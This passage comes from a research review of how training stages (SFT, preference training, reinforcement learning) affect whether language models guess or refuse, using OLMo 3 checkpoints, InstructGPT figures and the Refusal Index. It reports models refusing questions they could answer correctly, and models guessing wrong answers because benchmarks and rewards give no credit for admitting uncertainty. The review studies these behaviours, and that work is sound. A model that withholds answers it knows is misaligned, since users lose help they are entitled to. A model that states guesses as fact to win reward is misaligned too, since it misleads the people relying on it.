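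They also trained a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show, without changing the answers. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. So useful information about which answers were right was available, even though reinforcement learning didn't clearly teach the model to use it. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored worse than refusing every question would have.

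A model may also learn to refuse only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than refusing whenever the chance of being correct is above just 10%. In one version, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, while correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%.

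In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When Wang and colleagues then tested the model without this instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model may have learned that a prompt without the instruction calls for an answer. Because these questions had no answer, the result may not apply to ordinary facts that a model doesn't know. Still, a test whose prompt encourages refusals may make a model look better than it is in ordinary use.

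Instructions at the time of use don't reliably produce refusals either. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they could refuse to answer and that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically refused less than 1% of the time, even though they were wrong often enough that refusing everything would have scored better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered, and presents a method for training a single model to follow different targets.

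None of these experiments directly tests whether errors learned from demonstrations survive later training. Most begin with a finished assistant, whose demonstrations the researchers neither chose nor examined. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a base model on claims it knows and another on claims it doesn't, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. If the copies ended up equally accurate and refused the same questions, the reinforcement learning would have erased the effect of the demonstrations. Becker and colleagues leave open a similar question, whether Recall Rewrite would add anything to reinforcement learning for factual accuracy.

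### OLMo 3 after each stage of training

Developers rarely release the checkpoints between a base model and the finished assistant. OLMo 3 7B is an exception, and Becker and colleagues tested it after each stage of training: SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. They used the same 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu entities as before, and the claim counts are again rounded.

| Checkpoint | Biographies: refused | True / false claims | Share true | WildHalu: refused | Share true |
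|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,600 / 10,500 | 30.7% | 7 | 77.9% |
| After preference training | 200 | 5,200 / 6,200 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,900 / 4,500 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.5% |

Training after SFT cut false claims in OLMo's biographies by more than half and slightly increased true ones. Any habit of guessing OLMo had after SFT therefore had much less effect on its biographies after this later training.

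Much of the improvement seems to come from the model declining to write about obscure people. After SFT, its biographies contained about 9 true claims and 21 false ones each. After preference training, they contained 17 true and still 21 false. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had stopped writing about the people it knew least about and wrote about the others much as before. Reinforcement learning then reduced the false claims to about 17 per biography, perhaps because the model wrote better, became more selective about whom it wrote about, or both. On WildHalu, where refusals remained rare, the share of true claims hardly changed.

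Preference training accounts for 191 of the 220 additional refusals, so a model can learn to refuse before reinforcement learning begins. The small further rise during reinforcement learning is a little surprising, because standard rewards for checkable tasks give no credit for a refusal, which should encourage guessing.

These checkpoints don't isolate the effect of the type of training, because the developers also changed the training data between stages. They also don't show how many refusals were justified. A model that had learned to be cautious about private individuals would also refuse many biographies and few WildHalu entities. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the SFT checkpoint had described the 229 refused people badly.

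Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on Tülu 3, a much larger collection than OASST1. That model refused one biography, and 34.4% of its claims were true. The finished Qwen assistant of the same size refused 243, and 60.5% of its claims were true. Adding demonstrations didn't produce the same caution, though the finished assistant differs in too many ways to credit later training alone. Recall Rewrite, which changes the demonstrations, led OLMo to refuse 120 biographies without any later training stages. It also raised OLMo's share of true claims to 47.3%, compared with 37.3% when the model was trained on the volunteers' original answers.

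### InstructGPT as an apparent counterexample

InstructGPT's results, raised earlier as an objection, seem to show the opposite. When OpenAI announced the model in January 2022, it reported hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT, and 17.2% after reinforcement learning.

However, this measure covers only *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Goldberg left such tasks out of the argument that demonstrations teach guessing. Even a true fact counts as a hallucination if the model adds it from memory. The measure therefore tests whether a model sticks to its source, and provides almost no evidence about how the model handles questions beyond its parametric knowledge.

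OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA are more relevant, because the model has to answer those questions from memory. The score rose from 0.206 after SFT to 0.413 after reinforcement learning (higher is better). TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so it isn't a good test of obscure facts either. But the increase is evidence that reinforcement learning didn't simply make InstructGPT less truthful.

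One plausible explanation for the rise in closed-domain hallucinations is that the people who ranked InstructGPT's answers preferred more detailed ones. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, and the model's reward came from their rankings, so this preference would have encouraged the model to go beyond the supplied text. OpenAI's figures don't test this explanation.

### Asking refused questions again

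A released model's refusal to answer a question doesn't show whether it could have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, therefore ask questions in two passes. The model may answer or refuse in the first pass, then must answer only the questions it refused in the second. If the second answer is correct, the refusal was probably unnecessary, although the model may have made a lucky guess.

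In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the model answers 300 correctly, gets 400 wrong and refuses 300 on the first pass. On the second pass, it gets 60 of the refused questions right. It could therefore answer 360 questions but refused 60 of them, a false refusal rate of 17%. It also refused 240 of the 640 questions it couldn't answer, or 38%. If it had refused 300 questions at random, about 108 of the refusals would have been false.

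Pan and colleagues turn such counts into a *Refusal Index*, which estimates how closely a model's probability of refusing a question follows its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 0 means the two are unrelated, and an index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse a question it is more likely to get wrong. The estimate assumes that both probabilities reflect underlying scores with a bell-shaped joint distribution. Under that assumption, the invented model has an index of about 0.36.

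The index is meant to measure how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, regardless of how many it refuses. Pan and colleagues gave models four prompts that called for different amounts of caution. The refusal rates changed a lot, but the index varied much less than the usual measures. Telling a model to be careful evidently makes it refuse more questions without making it much better at choosing which ones to refuse.

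On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the index averaged 0.48 across five open models, ranging from 0.36 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-72B. The average fell to 0.24 when the prompt supplied contradictory documents and to 0.32 when the documents didn't contain the answer. All these models refuse better than chance, but far from perfectly.

Across 16 models, size had no strong relationship with the index, and accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the variation. The best predictor was a model's family, such as Claude or Qwen. Claude models had the highest scores. Most Qwen models also scored higher than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower. Developers have since replaced the newest models tested, which were from 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Comparable figures for newer models are hard to find.

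The importance of the model family suggests that training practices matter, but it doesn't show which ones. Companies differ in their annotators, pre-training data, rewards, safety rules and use of model-written demonstrations. The index also isn't a false refusal rate. A model that refuses 5% of questions can have the same index as one that refuses 50%, though the second will usually withhold many more correct answers.

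### Other causes of guessing and refusing

A model might guess because developers want high benchmark scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model can never score higher by admitting uncertainty than by guessing. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score a refusal below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. If developers choose training methods by these scores, they will tend to choose methods that produce guessing, whoever wrote the demonstrations.

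They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is the earlier formula solved for the penalty. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They argue from incentives and don't test what happens when developers use different benchmarks. Wei and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work, since reinforcement learning that gave no credit for refusals eliminated refusals. It is harder to establish how much benchmarks influence the training of real assistants.

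Kalai and colleagues also argue that base models will make things up even if their training data contain no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data estimates the share the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. If an assistant invents birthdays after SFT, the behavior may therefore come from pre-training rather than from the demonstrations, which failed to correct it.

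Raters may also influence a model's answers, because preference training rewards whatever they like, including the longer answers that ChatGPT's trainers preferred. Preference training increased false claims in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, but Wei and colleagues' evidence is mixed. In a comparison using InstructGPT-style reinforcement learning, Llama's wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8% when it answered without documents but fell from 54.1% to 49.6% when it had them. OLMo's preference training greatly increased its refusals. The effect of preference training probably depends on which answers the raters, or the models that stand in for them, choose between.

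Calibration can also get worse after SFT. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. A finished model that sounds overconfident may have been better calibrated earlier in training.

Safety training could also explain unnecessary refusals, since it could teach a model to refuse whole topics. Son and colleagues found that refusals for safety and for ignorance have similar internal representations. The two-pass test can't distinguish between the possible causes because they would all produce the same answers. For example, a model might decline to say where a minor politician was born, then give the right town when required to answer. It may have copied annotators who didn't know such things, learned to be careful about people, or learned from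 a reward that penalized errors heavily.

### What can be traced to annotators

Checkpoints support some conclusions that a finished model alone can't. OLMo refused only 9 biographies after SFT, so copying demonstrations can't by itself explain most of its later refusals. Preference training may have strengthened a tendency that the demonstrations introduced, but most of the observed increase in refusals came during preference training. The source of the guesses is less clear, because they were already common after SFT and could have come from the base model, from demonstrations that went beyond its knowledge, or from both. The controlled experiments suggest that such demonstrations contribute to guessing, but nobody seems to have measured how much they did so in OLMo.

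To show learned withholding, researchers would have to link a model's refusals to gaps in the annotators' knowledge. If the annotators knew football but not opera, as in the earlier example, the finished assistant should refuse many more opera questions than football questions in the first pass, then answer them correctly in the second. Researchers would need to compare equally obscure facts that the base model knew equally well, and check that the difference was already present after SFT. They would also need the demonstrations and some record of what the annotators knew, which companies rarely publish.

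The same comparison would be useful if another model had written the demonstrations, as is now common. Its knowledge would be easier to test than a person's, because researchers could ask it the same questions. But a match between its gaps and the assistant's refusals might only mean that both models had learned from similar text. Only training on different demonstrations could rule that out.

Finished models therefore give little direct evidence for or against either effect. They show that assistants guess at some questions they can't answer and refuse some they can, and that later training can change both rates considerably. An assistant that rarely does either could have learned both habits from its annotators and lost them in later training, and an assistant that often does either could have learned the habit from its rewards.
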